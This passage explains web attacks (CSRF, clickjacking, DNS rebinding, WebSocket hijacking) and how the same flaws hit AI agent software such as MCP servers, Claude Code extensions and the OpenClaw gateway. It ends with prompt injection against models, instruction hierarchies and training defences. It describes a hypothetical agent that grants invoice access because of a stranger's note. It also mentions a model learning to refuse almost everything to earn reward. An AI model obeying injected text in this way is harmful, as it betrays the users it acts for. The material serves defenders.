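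They found policies on 2,295 sites, or 0.23%. Among the top thousand sites the figure was 2.8%, and nearly all of those sites belonged to Google or Meta. The median site with a policy applied it to only 2.17% of the endpoints tested. Only about 11% of the protected endpoints were for POST requests, so many of the policies were probably meant to stop other attacks, such as stealing data by loading it as a script.

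The scan ran without logging in, so it could have missed policies on private pages, but the researchers logged in to 61 sites and found no policies there either. Many of the other 99.77% of sites use tokens or SameSite cookies to defend against CSRF instead. Willison noted in 2018 that CSRF had dropped off a well-known list of the top ten web vulnerabilities. The stated reason was that web frameworks now protected against it by default.

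Bernardo and colleagues suggest that sites have been slow to adopt Fetch Metadata because they already have other defences and because few frameworks support it. Framework support has begun to grow since they searched for it in June 2025. Version 1.25 of the Go programming language added a check in August 2025, and Willison replaced tokens with a similar check in Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, in April 2026. Lock's *Understanding the Fetch Metadata HTTP headers* says that Microsoft's .NET 11 is also due to use the headers. Go's check also stops one host on a site from forging requests to another, because it rejects `same-site` requests that could change something.

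### What the service can see

The table compares two POST requests that the accounting service could receive from a modern browser: one sent when the manager submits the service's own form, and one sent when an attacker's page submits a forged form.

| Part of the request | Genuine form | Forged form |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | The manager's | The manager's, unless SameSite keeps it out |
| Secret token | Correct | Missing or wrong |
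| Origin | The accounting service | The attacker's site, or "null" |
| Sec-Fetch-Site | `same-origin` | `cross-site` |

Vulnerable sites checked only the cookie, which can be identical in both cases. A correct token lets the service infer that its own page sent the request. The last two headers describe what caused the request, and the browser adds them without any work by the site's developers.

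The service can trust these headers because the attacker has to go through the manager's browser to use the manager's cookie, and the browser fills in the headers itself. Anyone can write a program that sends a false Origin header, but that program wouldn't have the cookie. Valsorda therefore recommends letting through requests that have neither header, because they don't come from a modern browser and so can't be CSRF.

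A service can be set up to accept requests from its sign-on partner and reject those from strangers, but on its own it can't tell which of them caused a particular request. The browser can tell, but it doesn't have the service's rules about which sites to accept. When browser makers tried to solve the problem with a new cookie default, browsers applied it without those rules and blocked legitimate logins. The Origin and Fetch Metadata headers instead give the service information about where a request came from, so the service can apply its own rules.

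### Clickjacking

An attacker can get past all of these checks by tricking the manager into submitting the genuine form. In clickjacking, the attacker's page loads the accounting service in an invisible frame and lines up the service's approval button with something the manager is likely to click, such as a button that plays a video. When the manager clicks, the accounting service's own page sends the request, so the token is correct, the Origin header names the accounting service, and Sec-Fetch-Site is `same-origin`.

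All of this is true. The service's page did cause the request, and the manager did click the button, but the manager didn't know what it would do.

Defences against clickjacking therefore act before the click. If the session cookie is Lax or Strict, the browser doesn't send it when another site loads the service in a frame, so the manager appears to be logged out and the button is useless. A service can also use the X-Frame-Options header to tell browsers not to display its pages in other sites' frames. Bernardo and colleagues found this header on 51.3% of the sites they scanned. With Fetch Metadata, the browser reports that it is loading the page into a frame, so the service can refuse the request. This requires a separate rule, because the Resource Isolation Policy allows requests that only open a page. After the click, the request looks just like a genuine approval, as it does when the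 manager's agent presses the button because of a stranger's note.

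## How did DNS rebinding make one origin cover two machines?

The same-origin policy and the Origin header both identify a service by its host name, but a browser has to look up a numerical address before it can connect. Whoever owns the name chooses the address. In DNS rebinding, an attacker makes one name refer first to the attacker's machine and then to somebody else's. The browser treats both machines as one origin, so a script from the first can read replies from the second.

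### Names and addresses

A browser uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to look up a host name and get one or more IP addresses, the numbers that networks use to deliver traffic. The domain's owner sets a time limit on each answer, after which the browser should look up the name again. Owners need this control to move a site to a new machine or send visitors elsewhere when a server fails.

Suppose the office manager's company keeps staff records on a server in the office. The server doesn't require a login, because a firewall blocks connections from outside. The manager opens an attacker's page on an office computer. The attacker then changes the DNS answer for the page's host name to the address of the records server, and a script on the page requests another file from that host name. The browser connects to the records server and gives the reply to the script, which can send it to the attacker.

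The request passes the same-origin check because the scheme, host and port haven't changed. The attacker doesn't need to break into the DNS, because a domain's owner can point it at any address, including the address of someone else's machine.

Unlike cross-site request forgery, rebinding lets the attacker's page read the reply. It also gets around some defences against forgery. The page can copy the secret token out of a service's forms, and Fetch Metadata doesn't help because the browser compares names to decide whether a request is `same-origin`.

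The attacker does not get the manager's logins, though. Browsers store cookies by host name, so they don't send the attacker's domain the cookies that the records server set under its real name. Rebinding works against services that trust a request because of where it comes from. That trust is another kind of ambient authority, which attaches to every request from a computer in a trusted location.

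### Java applets and DNS pinning

*Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, 2009) traces the problem to 1996, when Dean, Felten and Wallach at Princeton found it in Java. Web pages could include small Java programs called applets, which were allowed to connect only to the server they came from. But Java identified that server by its domain name, and a DNS answer can list several addresses for one name. An attacker could list both their own server and the target under the attacker's domain, and Java would let the applet connect to either. Java's developers later restricted each applet to the address it came from.

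In 2001, security researchers described the version of DNS rebinding in which the DNS answer changes over time. The usual defence in browsers was DNS pinning. After the first lookup, the browser kept using the same address for a fixed period, whatever time limit the domain's owner had set.

A browser that keeps using one address for a site can't reach the site after it moves, so browser makers pinned addresses only briefly or dropped the pin when a server stopped responding. Internet Explorer 7 pinned an address for 30 minutes, but if the server became unavailable and the DNS answer had listed another address, it switched to that one within a second. Safari 3 pinned addresses for only one second.

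Plug-ins made pinning even less reliable. Most browsers at the time ran Java and Adobe's Flash Player, which could look up names separately from the browser. The browser could have one address for a name while Java had another, and an attacker could use both to reach the two machines. A shared record of addresses would have prevented this mismatch, but browser makers were reluctant to offer one because changes to the plug-in interface tended to break things.

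Jackson and colleagues also tested a looser form of pinning, which let a name move between addresses in the same block of 256. Under this rule, an attacker would need a server in the same block as the target, which is much harder to arrange. They looked up 336 host names used by the 100 most popular English-language sites every ten minutes for a day, and about 42% of the names gave more than one address. For these names, strict pinning would have let a browser use 16.4% of the addresses on average, compared with 81.3% under the looser rule. But even very loose rules break some legitimate uses. For example, many companies give one name a public address for outsiders and a private one for staff, so the name appears to rebind when an employee connects to the company's network from home.

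Another proposal made the IP address a fourth part of the origin, so that the two machines in a rebinding attack would have different origins. But pages would still load scripts by host name, so the proposal has the same weakness that Jackson and Barth found in other finer-grained origins. If a page on the records server loads a script from its own host name, the attacker may be able to supply that script. The change would also have broken long-running applications such as Gmail whenever they switched to a backup server.

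### The cost of an attack

To find out how practical rebinding was, the researchers bought an advertisement that exploited a weakness in Flash Player. They ran it on three nights in April 2007, for $10 a night. Without needing a click, the ad made each visitor's browser fetch a document from a stand-in target, a machine in the researchers' laboratory.

The researchers counted 50,951 appearances of the ad. The attack worked in 30,636 of them, from 27,480 different IP addresses. Access ended when the visitor left the page, typically after about half a minute, though a quarter of the appearances lasted more than four minutes.

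The ad cost $0.50 per thousand appearances and reached about 54 different IP addresses for every 100 appearances. At that rate, reaching 100,000 addresses would take about 185,000 appearances and cost about $93. This is the basis for the estimate that an attacker could temporarily hijack 100,000 IP addresses for less than $100.

Hijacking an IP address means sending traffic that appears to come from it. Some services used the address as proof of identity. The ACM Digital Library, for instance, often recognised subscribers by their addresses. An attacker could also break into another system through a visitor's connection, and that system's logs would record the visitor's address, wrongly implicating the visitor.

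Adobe, Sun and Microsoft adopted the researchers' proposals for their plug-ins, which blocked the cheapest and most powerful forms of the attack. Attackers could still use rebinding through the browser alone.

### Getting the machine to confirm the name

DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures for DNS, does not prevent rebinding. It lets software check that an answer came from the domain's owner, but in a rebinding attack the attacker owns the domain and can sign both answers.

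A label is only as reliable as its binding to the thing it labels. DNSSEC proves that the owner of a name chose the address, but not that the owner of the address approved the name. Jackson and colleagues argued that preventing rebinding requires that approval, with the address's owner making the final decision about which names may refer to it.

Validating the Host header is a way to get this approval that takes little work. Browsers send this header in each request with the host name they are trying to reach, and a page's scripts can't change it. When the manager's browser connects to the records server, the header still contains the attacker's domain, so the server can protect itself by refusing requests for any name other than its own.

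A server can also check the Origin header against a list of origins it accepts. Checking that the Origin and Host headers match is not enough, because in a rebinding attack both contain the attacker's domain.

With HTTPS, the browser requires the machine to present a certificate for the requested name and prove that it holds the matching key. The records server has no certificate for the attacker's domain, so the connection fails. Jackson and colleagues noted that a related attack on HTTPS sites would typically work only if the user dismissed a certificate warning.

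Many of the machines most at risk can't easily use either check. A home router often has no record of the host name of its own settings page, so it has nothing to compare the Host header with, and local devices often lack HTTPS. For these machines, the researchers recommended a network filter that rejects any DNS answer that maps an outside name to an internal address. They wrote a 300-line program called dnswall to do this, and several open-source router projects adopted similar protection.

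Such filters have limits too. In *Stopping DNS Rebinding Attacks in the Browser*, Hazhirpasand, Ale Ebrahim and Nierstrasz assessed the defences proposed in earlier studies and found that none could entirely stop the attack, partly because encryption prevents network equipment from inspecting the traffic.

### Browser limits on local networks

Some browsers now check the address as well as the name. WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft standard with editors from Google, divides IP addresses into three groups. Public addresses mean the same thing everywhere, local addresses have meaning only within one network, and a computer uses loopback addresses to refer to itself. The browser records which group each page came from. If a page from a public address tries to reach a local or loopback address, the browser asks the user for permission.

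The browser applies the check to the address it has connected to, so an attacker can't avoid it by changing the DNS answer. Pages loaded without encryption can't request permission, so the browser blocks their local requests. An attacker who uses HTTPS to get past that rule must then pass the certificate check. There are some exceptions for now. For example, Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* describes a trial that lets some unencrypted pages make local requests.

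When Chao, a Chrome engineer, requested a review of the design in 2025, the request used Hardy's term to describe the problem, saying that public websites could use the browser as a "confused deputy" with access to the user's local network.

Under an earlier design, Private Network Access, the browser sent the local device a preliminary request, and the device, rather than the user, had to opt in. This caused compatibility problems and offered no protection when a website and a local program were working together. In June 2025, researchers revealed that Meta and Yandex had tracked hundreds of millions of Android users by having scripts on websites exchange identifiers with the companies' apps on the same phone. Under the earlier design, those apps could have opted in.

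van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis on the new design, judges that the permission prompts are effective against traditional DNS rebinding. The weak point is the person answering them. Van Ieperen visited 45,000 websites automatically and found many requests to local devices, mostly from scripts that detect bots, developers' mistakes and attempts to contact an installed app. If ordinary sites keep triggering the prompt, users may get into the habit of accepting it.

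Chrome introduced the prompt in version 142, in October 2025, and Microsoft's Edge followed in version 143, according to Esri's *What to know about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025). Chrome 145 split the permission in two, so that a user can let a site contact devices on the network but not programs on the user's own computer. Firefox and Safari did not enforce the limits as of spring 2026, according to a Visualware support page (2026), but van Ieperen reports that Firefox's test builds include them and that Apple intends to support the standard.

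Even Chrome's protection is incomplete. WICG's draft notes that Chromium restricts requests from public pages but doesn't yet ask for permission when a page from one local machine contacts another.

### The same flaw in agent software

MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, often run on the user's computer, where they may have access to files or a command line. The agent's host application can exchange messages with the server directly through a method called stdio, which web pages can't reach. Alternatively, the server can accept HTTP requests at `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself.

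A browser runs code from strangers, and it can contact a server on `localhost` because it runs on the same computer. A developer might overlook this and assume the server is safe without a login because only local programs can contact it.

Developers usually build MCP servers with an official software kit. On 2 December 2025, the MCP project disclosed that two of these kits included protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) covers the TypeScript kit before version 1.24.0, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) covers the Python kit before version 1.23.0.

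An attack was possible only if the server used HTTP, ran on `localhost` without authentication and still had the protection off. The user also had to visit a malicious website. The site could then call the server's tools or read its data on the user's behalf. The protocol's security guidance already advised against running HTTP servers locally without authentication. NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail*, the US government's record of the TypeScript flaw, lists a severity of 7.6 out of 10 and classifies the weakness as an insecure default.

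The attacker's page sends its requests straight to the server, bypassing the model, so the attacker doesn't need to trick an agent and the host application never shows its approval prompts. The official Java kit had a similar flaw before version 1.0.0. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-35568 Detail* (2026), an attacker could call any tool "as if they were a locally running MCP connected AI agent". The server didn't check the header that would have shown that the request came from a web page.

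Since the December fixes, servers built with the kits' standard functions check incoming headers by default when they run on `localhost`. Developers with custom setups still have to add the check themselves, so updating the kit may not be enough.

The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Streamable HTTP* (2026), requires servers to validate the Origin header on all incoming connections. If the header is present and invalid, the server must refuse the request with a 403 error, a rule the project clarified in November 2025. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that local servers accept connections only through `localhost` and that all servers use proper authentication.

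A request with no Origin header can still get through. This has mattered less since the July 2026 revision, under which servers receive all messages as POST requests. Modern browsers include the Origin header in POST requests, so a request without one probably didn't come from a web page.

The MCP specification required servers to check the header before all the kits did so. GCVE's *GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468* (2026) says that the Java kit had skipped the check "in violation of the MCP specification". According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34742 Detail*, the Go kit left its protection off by default until version 1.4.0. The Rust kit didn't validate the Host header until its own version 1.4.0, in April 2026. Mondoo's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* warns that an attacker could run code on the victim's computer, because MCP servers often have the user's privileges and control developer tools. Van Ieperen describes such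 an attack on MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, gave users no way to restrict host names before version 0.25.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-11624 Detail* (2026) lists a severity of 9.4 for this flaw. That version added a list of allowed hosts alongside the existing list of allowed origins, but both lists still allow everything by default because stricter defaults could break existing setups. The server prints a warning when it starts, but users who ignore it are no better protected than before.

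## Why did WebSocket connections escape the same-origin policy?

Cross-site WebSocket hijacking lets an attacker use the victim's login and read the replies, whereas cross-site request forgery allows only the first and DNS rebinding only the second. The attacker's page opens a two-way connection to a service where the user is logged in, and the browser attaches the user's cookies. This doesn't require a browser bug, because browsers don't apply the same-origin policy to WebSocket connections. The browser tells the server the page's origin, and the server must decide whether to reject the connection.

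### The opening handshake

In ordinary web traffic, the browser sends a request and the server answers it. This is awkward for chat, live share prices or a document that several people edit at once, because the server can't send an update until the browser requests one. Many sites make the browser send a new request every minute or so, but most of these requests return nothing new. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open, so either side can send a message at any time.

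*The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011), also known as RFC 6455, came out in the same month as Barth's RFC on origins. It starts each connection with a handshake:

1. The browser sends a GET request with a header asking to switch to the WebSocket protocol. Other headers give the host name it is trying to reach, the origin of the page that asked for the connection, and a random value. The request may also carry cookies.
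2. The server joins the random value to a fixed string from the standard, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the result, and returns it with a status code that means "switching protocols".
3. The browser checks the hash. If it is correct, the connection opens. If not, the browser drops the connection before the page can send anything.

After the opening handshake, each message has only a few bytes of header, which give its type and length but not its origin. The server therefore receives the origin only once, during the handshake, and its decision to accept the connection applies to everything either side sends until the connection closes.

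The hash proves that the server understands WebSockets and has read this handshake. This stops a page from using a WebSocket to talk to a server that wasn't built for one, such as a mail server. A correct hash shows only that the server agreed to use the protocol, although Fette and Melnikov describe it as having "opted-in" to communication with the page's code. Without a further check, the server will send a correct hash to any page that requests a connection. Fette and Melnikov acknowledge in the RFC that a server that doesn't validate the origin "will accept connections from anywhere". They recommend the check for servers meant only for certain sites, but don't require it.

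### Reading as well as writing

Schneider (2013) came across the weakness while testing applications and named the attack in *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)*. He imagined a share-trading service that sends customers portfolio updates and takes their orders over the same WebSocket connection. If a logged-in customer visits an attacker's page, that page can open its own connection to the service. The browser attaches the customer's session cookie, as the standard allows, and the service treats the connection as the customer's. The attacker's page can then read the portfolio and place orders.

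An attacker who forges an ordinary request has to write everything in advance without seeing the service's response, but over a WebSocket the attacker's script can request information, read the response and base its next message on it.

Schneider pointed out that WebSockets reverse the usual default. Over HTTP, the browser stops a page from reading replies from other origins unless the service allows it through CORS, so developers are protected from this kind of reading even if they have never heard of CORS. With a WebSocket, the browser passes on the replies unless the service refuses the connection, which leaves a service exposed if its developer hasn't considered the risk.

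A new channel can also undo protection that a service already has. Include Security's *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking Exploitation in 2025* (2025) describes a large web application the company tested for a client. The application accepted HTTP requests only in a format that browsers won't send to another origin without first checking that the server allows it, so ordinary request forgery failed. But its developers had made the same functions available through a WebSocket that didn't check the origin. An attacker's page could use that connection to do anything the user could, including delete the account.

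### What an Origin check proves

A server can prevent the attack by comparing the Origin header with a list of accepted origins and refusing the handshake if none match. It has to compare the whole origin, because an attacker can set up a host name that begins with an accepted one.

Fette and Melnikov explain that checking the Origin header covers cases where the server can trust the browser but not the author of the script the browser is running. Other programs can send a false header, so an acceptable origin means the connection came either from a page on that origin or from a program that faked the header.

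As with forged forms, an Origin check is enough for a service that also checks the user's cookie. Without a login, the check keeps out unwelcome web pages but doesn't stop other programs that can reach the server.

Schneider's other countermeasure was a secret token like those that protect forms. Tokens take more work with WebSockets because a script can't add its own headers to the handshake, though Include Security notes that the page can send the token in its first message instead. Schneider thought it was even better to ignore the login cookie and have the page authenticate separately over the connection. The connection then has no ambient authority, because the browser can't supply those credentials automatically.

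### How many servers leave it out

The best available count of websites using WebSockets is from May 2020. Murley, Ma and colleagues (*WebSocket Adoption and the Landscape of the Real-Time Web*, 2021) visited the million most popular websites and stayed on each page for a minute. They found WebSockets on 55,805 sites, which connected to only 7,624 different servers because many sites used the same outside suppliers.

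The researchers then tried to connect to each server with a script that gave an unrelated domain as its origin. About 74% of the servers accepted the connection and sent data. The test relied on a limit of the Origin header, which a script running outside a browser can set to any value.

This doesn't mean that 74% of the servers were vulnerable. Most of those that accepted the connection belonged to trackers, analytics companies and advertising networks, which want connections from as many websites as possible. Providers with more reason to care about security, such as gaming services, tended to refuse. But the researchers visited only front pages and didn't log in, so they would have missed many of the servers where a hijacked session could do the most harm.

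Software defaults help explain the result. Murley and colleagues found that two major WebSocket libraries, socket.io and sockjs, let developers set the allowed origins but accepted every origin by default. A missing check is also easy to overlook because the service's own pages connect without it. Son and Shmatikov had found that origin checks were also missing on sites that received messages through postMessage.

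### What cookie changes have altered

Browser makers have since made the attack harder by sending fewer cookies. Include Security built a small test application and tried the attack in several browsers in April 2025.

Chrome's Lax default keeps the session cookie out of a WebSocket handshake from another site. The two-minute exception for new cookies doesn't apply, because it covers only POST requests that open a page. Firefox instead uses Total Cookie Protection, which keeps a separate cookie store for each site the user visits. When an attacker's page connects to the accounting service, Firefox uses the attacker's site's store, which doesn't contain the manager's session cookie. Safari blocks cookies in this situation too. Include Security concluded that its 2021 attack on a service without a SameSite setting would no longer work in any major browser.

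The attack still worked in Chrome and Edge with default settings if the service had set its cookie to SameSite=None. Firefox blocked the attack even with this cookie setting. Include Security suggests that many services use SameSite=None because their login system runs on a different site. Such services often rely on tokens to stop forged requests but don't apply them to the WebSocket handshake.

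Mozilla designed Total Cookie Protection to prevent tracking, and it helps against hijacking only as a side effect. Users can turn it off, and a developer can remove the protection of Lax cookies by changing the setting for an unrelated reason. Include Security still recommends the Origin check as the best defence.

Cookie changes don't affect servers that don't use cookies. One of Include Security's clients made a network camera that let anyone on the same network watch the video and change some settings without logging in. After the manufacturer added a WebSocket, a malicious website could do both through the browser of anyone on that network.

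The researcher expected Chrome's Private Network Access rules to stop this, but the attack still worked in every browser. Before opening a WebSocket, browsers don't send the preliminary request that those rules relied on. The tests predate Chrome's permission prompt.

### The Claude Code extensions

Like the camera, local agent software often runs a server that trusts whatever can reach it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually runs from a command line, but Anthropic also makes extensions that connect it to code editors so that it can see, for example, which files are open. Before June 2025, these extensions ran a WebSocket server on the user's computer that neither checked the Origin header nor asked for a password or token, so any website the user visited could connect to it.

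What an attacker could do depended on the editor, according to OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025), which reproduces Anthropic's advisory. In VS Code and editors based on it, an attacker could read any file and see what the programmer had open or selected. The attacker could also run code, but only if the programmer had a Jupyter notebook (a document containing runnable code) open and accepted a malicious prompt. In JetBrains editors, the attacker could see selected text, the names of open files and syntax errors. The advisory rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10.

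Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that the extension was an MCP server but communicated over WebSocket, which the MCP specification doesn't cover. The specification's rule about checking the Origin header applies only to its HTTP transport, so a developer could follow the specification and still leave a WebSocket unprotected. The extension accepted only local connections, but these included connections from the user's browser.

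Anthropic released a patch on 13 June 2025. The extension now stores a secret token in a local file that websites can't read, and Claude Code has to present the token when it connects. NVD classifies the flaw as missing origin validation, but a token suits this case better than an Origin check because the legitimate client is a command-line program, which an Origin header can't authenticate.

### The OpenClaw gateway

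A token works only while it stays secret. OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. A program called the gateway controls it, and users manage the gateway through a web page that stores the gateway's token.

That page could take the gateway's address from the link the user had followed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that the page connected to this address and sent the token without checking the address first, and NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* adds that it connected without prompting the user. An attacker could therefore obtain the token by getting a user to click a prepared link or visit a malicious site. With the token, the attacker could connect to the user's gateway, change the rules that restricted the agent's tools, and run code on the computer. Limiting the gateway to local connections didn't prevent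 this, because the user's own browser sent the token out. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29.

Here the missing check was on the address the page connected to, whereas in the attack Schneider described it was on the origin of an incoming connection. This case is closer to Hardy's compiler, because the attacker supplied the address and the software used the authority of the user's page to connect to it.

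Other OpenClaw flaws do fit Schneider's pattern. NVD (2026) describes one in an optional relay between OpenClaw and the user's browser. The relay accepted WebSocket connections without a token, so a website could steal session cookies and run scripts in other tabs, which the same-origin policy is supposed to prevent. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.1.

The gateway checked origins for some kinds of connection but not others. GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) reports that a malicious page could try to guess the password of a gateway on the user's computer. GitLab rates this only medium severity because the attacker would have to guess correctly. According to Miggo, version 2026.2.25 extended the Origin check to all browsers that connect directly and stopped exempting local connections from the limit on failed guesses.

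OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) explains that the gateway still skipped its Origin check for connections through a trusted proxy, a server that identifies users and forwards their requests. So a page from any origin could connect through the proxy under the user's identity and obtain administrator access. Since version 2026.3.11, the gateway has checked the origin of every browser connection, with or without a proxy.

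### Later cases

Other products have had the same problem. GCVE's *Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets* lists 77 vulnerabilities of this type across all kinds of software. That count depends on how people classify their reports, so it is a poor guide to how common the flaw is. New cases were still appearing in October 2026, including one in Network-AI, whose dashboard checked neither the origin nor a token. A malicious page could read the roles and task descriptions of the user's agents until version 5.15.2 fixed the flaw.

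Developers who do write the check may have to write it again when the protocol changes. Punk, a Perl package that handles web requests, checked the Origin header on its WebSocket addresses. But in newer versions of HTTP, a WebSocket handshake arrives as a different kind of request, and Punk also matched these requests to its ordinary addresses, where it didn't check the header. A page from another origin could therefore learn which addresses on the server returned a successful response. Version 0.55 fixed the flaw.

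## Can a model tell whose instruction it is reading?

A server that checks the Origin header compares a short label with a list, and the wording of the request can't affect the comparison. An agent's software labels text too, using roles such as user and tool. But the model reads the labels along with the text, so it has to learn to give the labels more weight. Training has made models much better at this, though they still sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, partly because they seem to judge who wrote a passage by how it sounds.

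### Role markers and the chain of command

The software around a model puts markers at the start and end of each message to show the message's role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that the company that supplies the model controls these markers, while an attacker controls the style of the text between them.

The markers are useful only if the model knows what each role is entitled to. OpenAI (2025) set this out in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition has six levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

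1. Root rules, which come only from the Model Spec and which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which OpenAI sets in the Spec or in system messages.
3. Instructions from the developer whose application uses the model.
4. Instructions from the user.
5. Guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override.
6. Text with no authority, which includes tool results, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside anyone's message.

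If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, or the later one if they are at the same level. Web pages reach an agent as tool results, so they belong to the last group. Any instructions in them "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow", and a random web page "should not be trusted at all".

Having no authority is different from having the lowest rank. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives a shorter version of the order (system, developer, user, tool), in which the model may follow a lower-ranked instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher one. Under that rule, the agent might be allowed to follow the note on the supplier's page, since the office manager never told it not to approve access requests. Under the fuller rule, it may not, because a tool result has no authority unless someone higher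 up has delegated it.

Users often delegate authority like this without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally wants it to follow the project's README file, which also arrives as a tool result. OpenAI therefore told its models to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and to follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and tell the user what it assumed.

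This is sensible advice for a careful assistant, but the result then depends on how the model interprets the situation, and a stranger can influence that. The commenter on the supplier's page made the access request look related to the task, so the agent would have to notice that sharing invoices is serious enough to ask about.

OpenAI has since updated the Spec, and the current edition dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new edition as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The section on that value contains an updated chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with an earlier one and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Manipulation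 by third parties is now one of three main categories of risk, whereas the October 2025 edition mentioned it as one way a model could end up with the wrong goal. OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it.

The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has more guidance on context, such as memories of earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a preference the model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. In one new example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. OpenAI still cautions that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

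Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, and decide how to act on it based on what its principals want. The two companies' documents differ more in style than on this point. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as emphasizing character and virtue.

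### Training with conflicting instructions

Writing down an order of authority doesn't make a model follow it. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced instruction-hierarchy training. They generated example conversations containing higher- and lower-ranked instructions, then trained the model to follow the lower-ranked instruction if it was compatible with the higher-ranked one and to respond as if it weren't there if the two conflicted.

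OpenAI's March 2026 successor, IH-Challenge, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and receives a reward for good ones. OpenAI had found three problems with the obvious approach. A model could fail because the instructions were too complicated, even if it understood which one should take priority. A second language model graded the responses, and it could make mistakes. And the model being trained could earn high rewards by refusing almost everything.

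The researchers therefore made the tasks very simple. Each one works as follows:

1. A message with a higher-ranked role gives an instruction, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No".
2. A message with a lower-ranked role tries to get the model to break that instruction.
3. The model writes the next message.
4. A short program checks whether the answer obeys the higher-ranked instruction, and the model earns a reward if it does.

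They also designed the tasks so that no single trick, such as always refusing, would earn high rewards on all of them. They trained a version of GPT-5 Mini this way and called it GPT-5 Mini-R. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| System message conflicts with user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer conflicts with user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System message conflicts with developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
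| Avoiding needless refusals (IH-Challenge) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against an older model, o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The trained model was much better at resolving most conflicts and no worse at science. It scored somewhat lower on the two measures that compare its answers with others, although OpenAI lists both under the heading "No capability regressions".

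None of these conflicts involves a web page. OpenAI tested prompt injection separately, with one public benchmark and one of its own, and the trained model did better on both. This is encouraging because the training tasks were much simpler than the attacks. But OpenAI describes its own benchmark as static, so the result covers a fixed set of attacks and doesn't show how the model would handle an attacker who changes tactics.

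### Marking untrusted text

Training depends on formatting, since a model can't give less weight to untrusted text unless it can tell where that text begins and ends. OpenAI advised developers to put such text in blocks labelled as untrusted where these are available, and otherwise in a structured format such as JSON. It warned that without this formatting, a model may find it extremely difficult to tell a stranger's instructions from the developer's.

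Some researchers have given models separate channels for instructions and data. In StruQ, a design that Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2024, the software puts the task in one part of the prompt and the outside text in another, with reserved markers between them. It deletes anything in the outside text that resembles these markers, so a stranger can't start a new instruction section. The researchers then trained the model on examples where the data section contains instructions and the correct response ignores them. For a successor called SecAlign, they used pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that ignores the inserted instruction over the one that follows it.

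Putting instructions and data in separate sections looks like the parameterised queries that solved SQL injection, but the separation isn't enforced inside the model, which uses both sections to work out its next word. The model ignores instructions in the data section only because it was trained to.

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, needs no new training. The software marks the untrusted text and tells the model never to follow instructions in marked text. The simplest version only puts markers at the two ends. Another puts an unusual character between the words, so every part of the text carries the mark and an attacker can't make the untrusted section appear to end early. A third encodes the whole text, which sets it apart more clearly but requires a model that can decode it reliably.

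Google uses spotlighting in Chrome's built-in agent and has trained the underlying Gemini model on known attacks. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, still describes the model that plans the agent's actions as "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection because it reads untrusted pages. Chrome also runs a classifier on every page the agent sees to look for text that targets the model, but Parker concedes that the classifier can't catch everything.

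### Recent scores

OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% against indirect prompt injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If these scores are the share of attacks that failed, about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about 1 in 35 indirect attacks. The score for indirect injection matters more for an agent that reads web pages.

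Developers also need harder tests, because the latest models had already reached top scores on the commonly used tests by July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses it to find and fix weaknesses in its other models before releasing them widely.

### The model and the software around it

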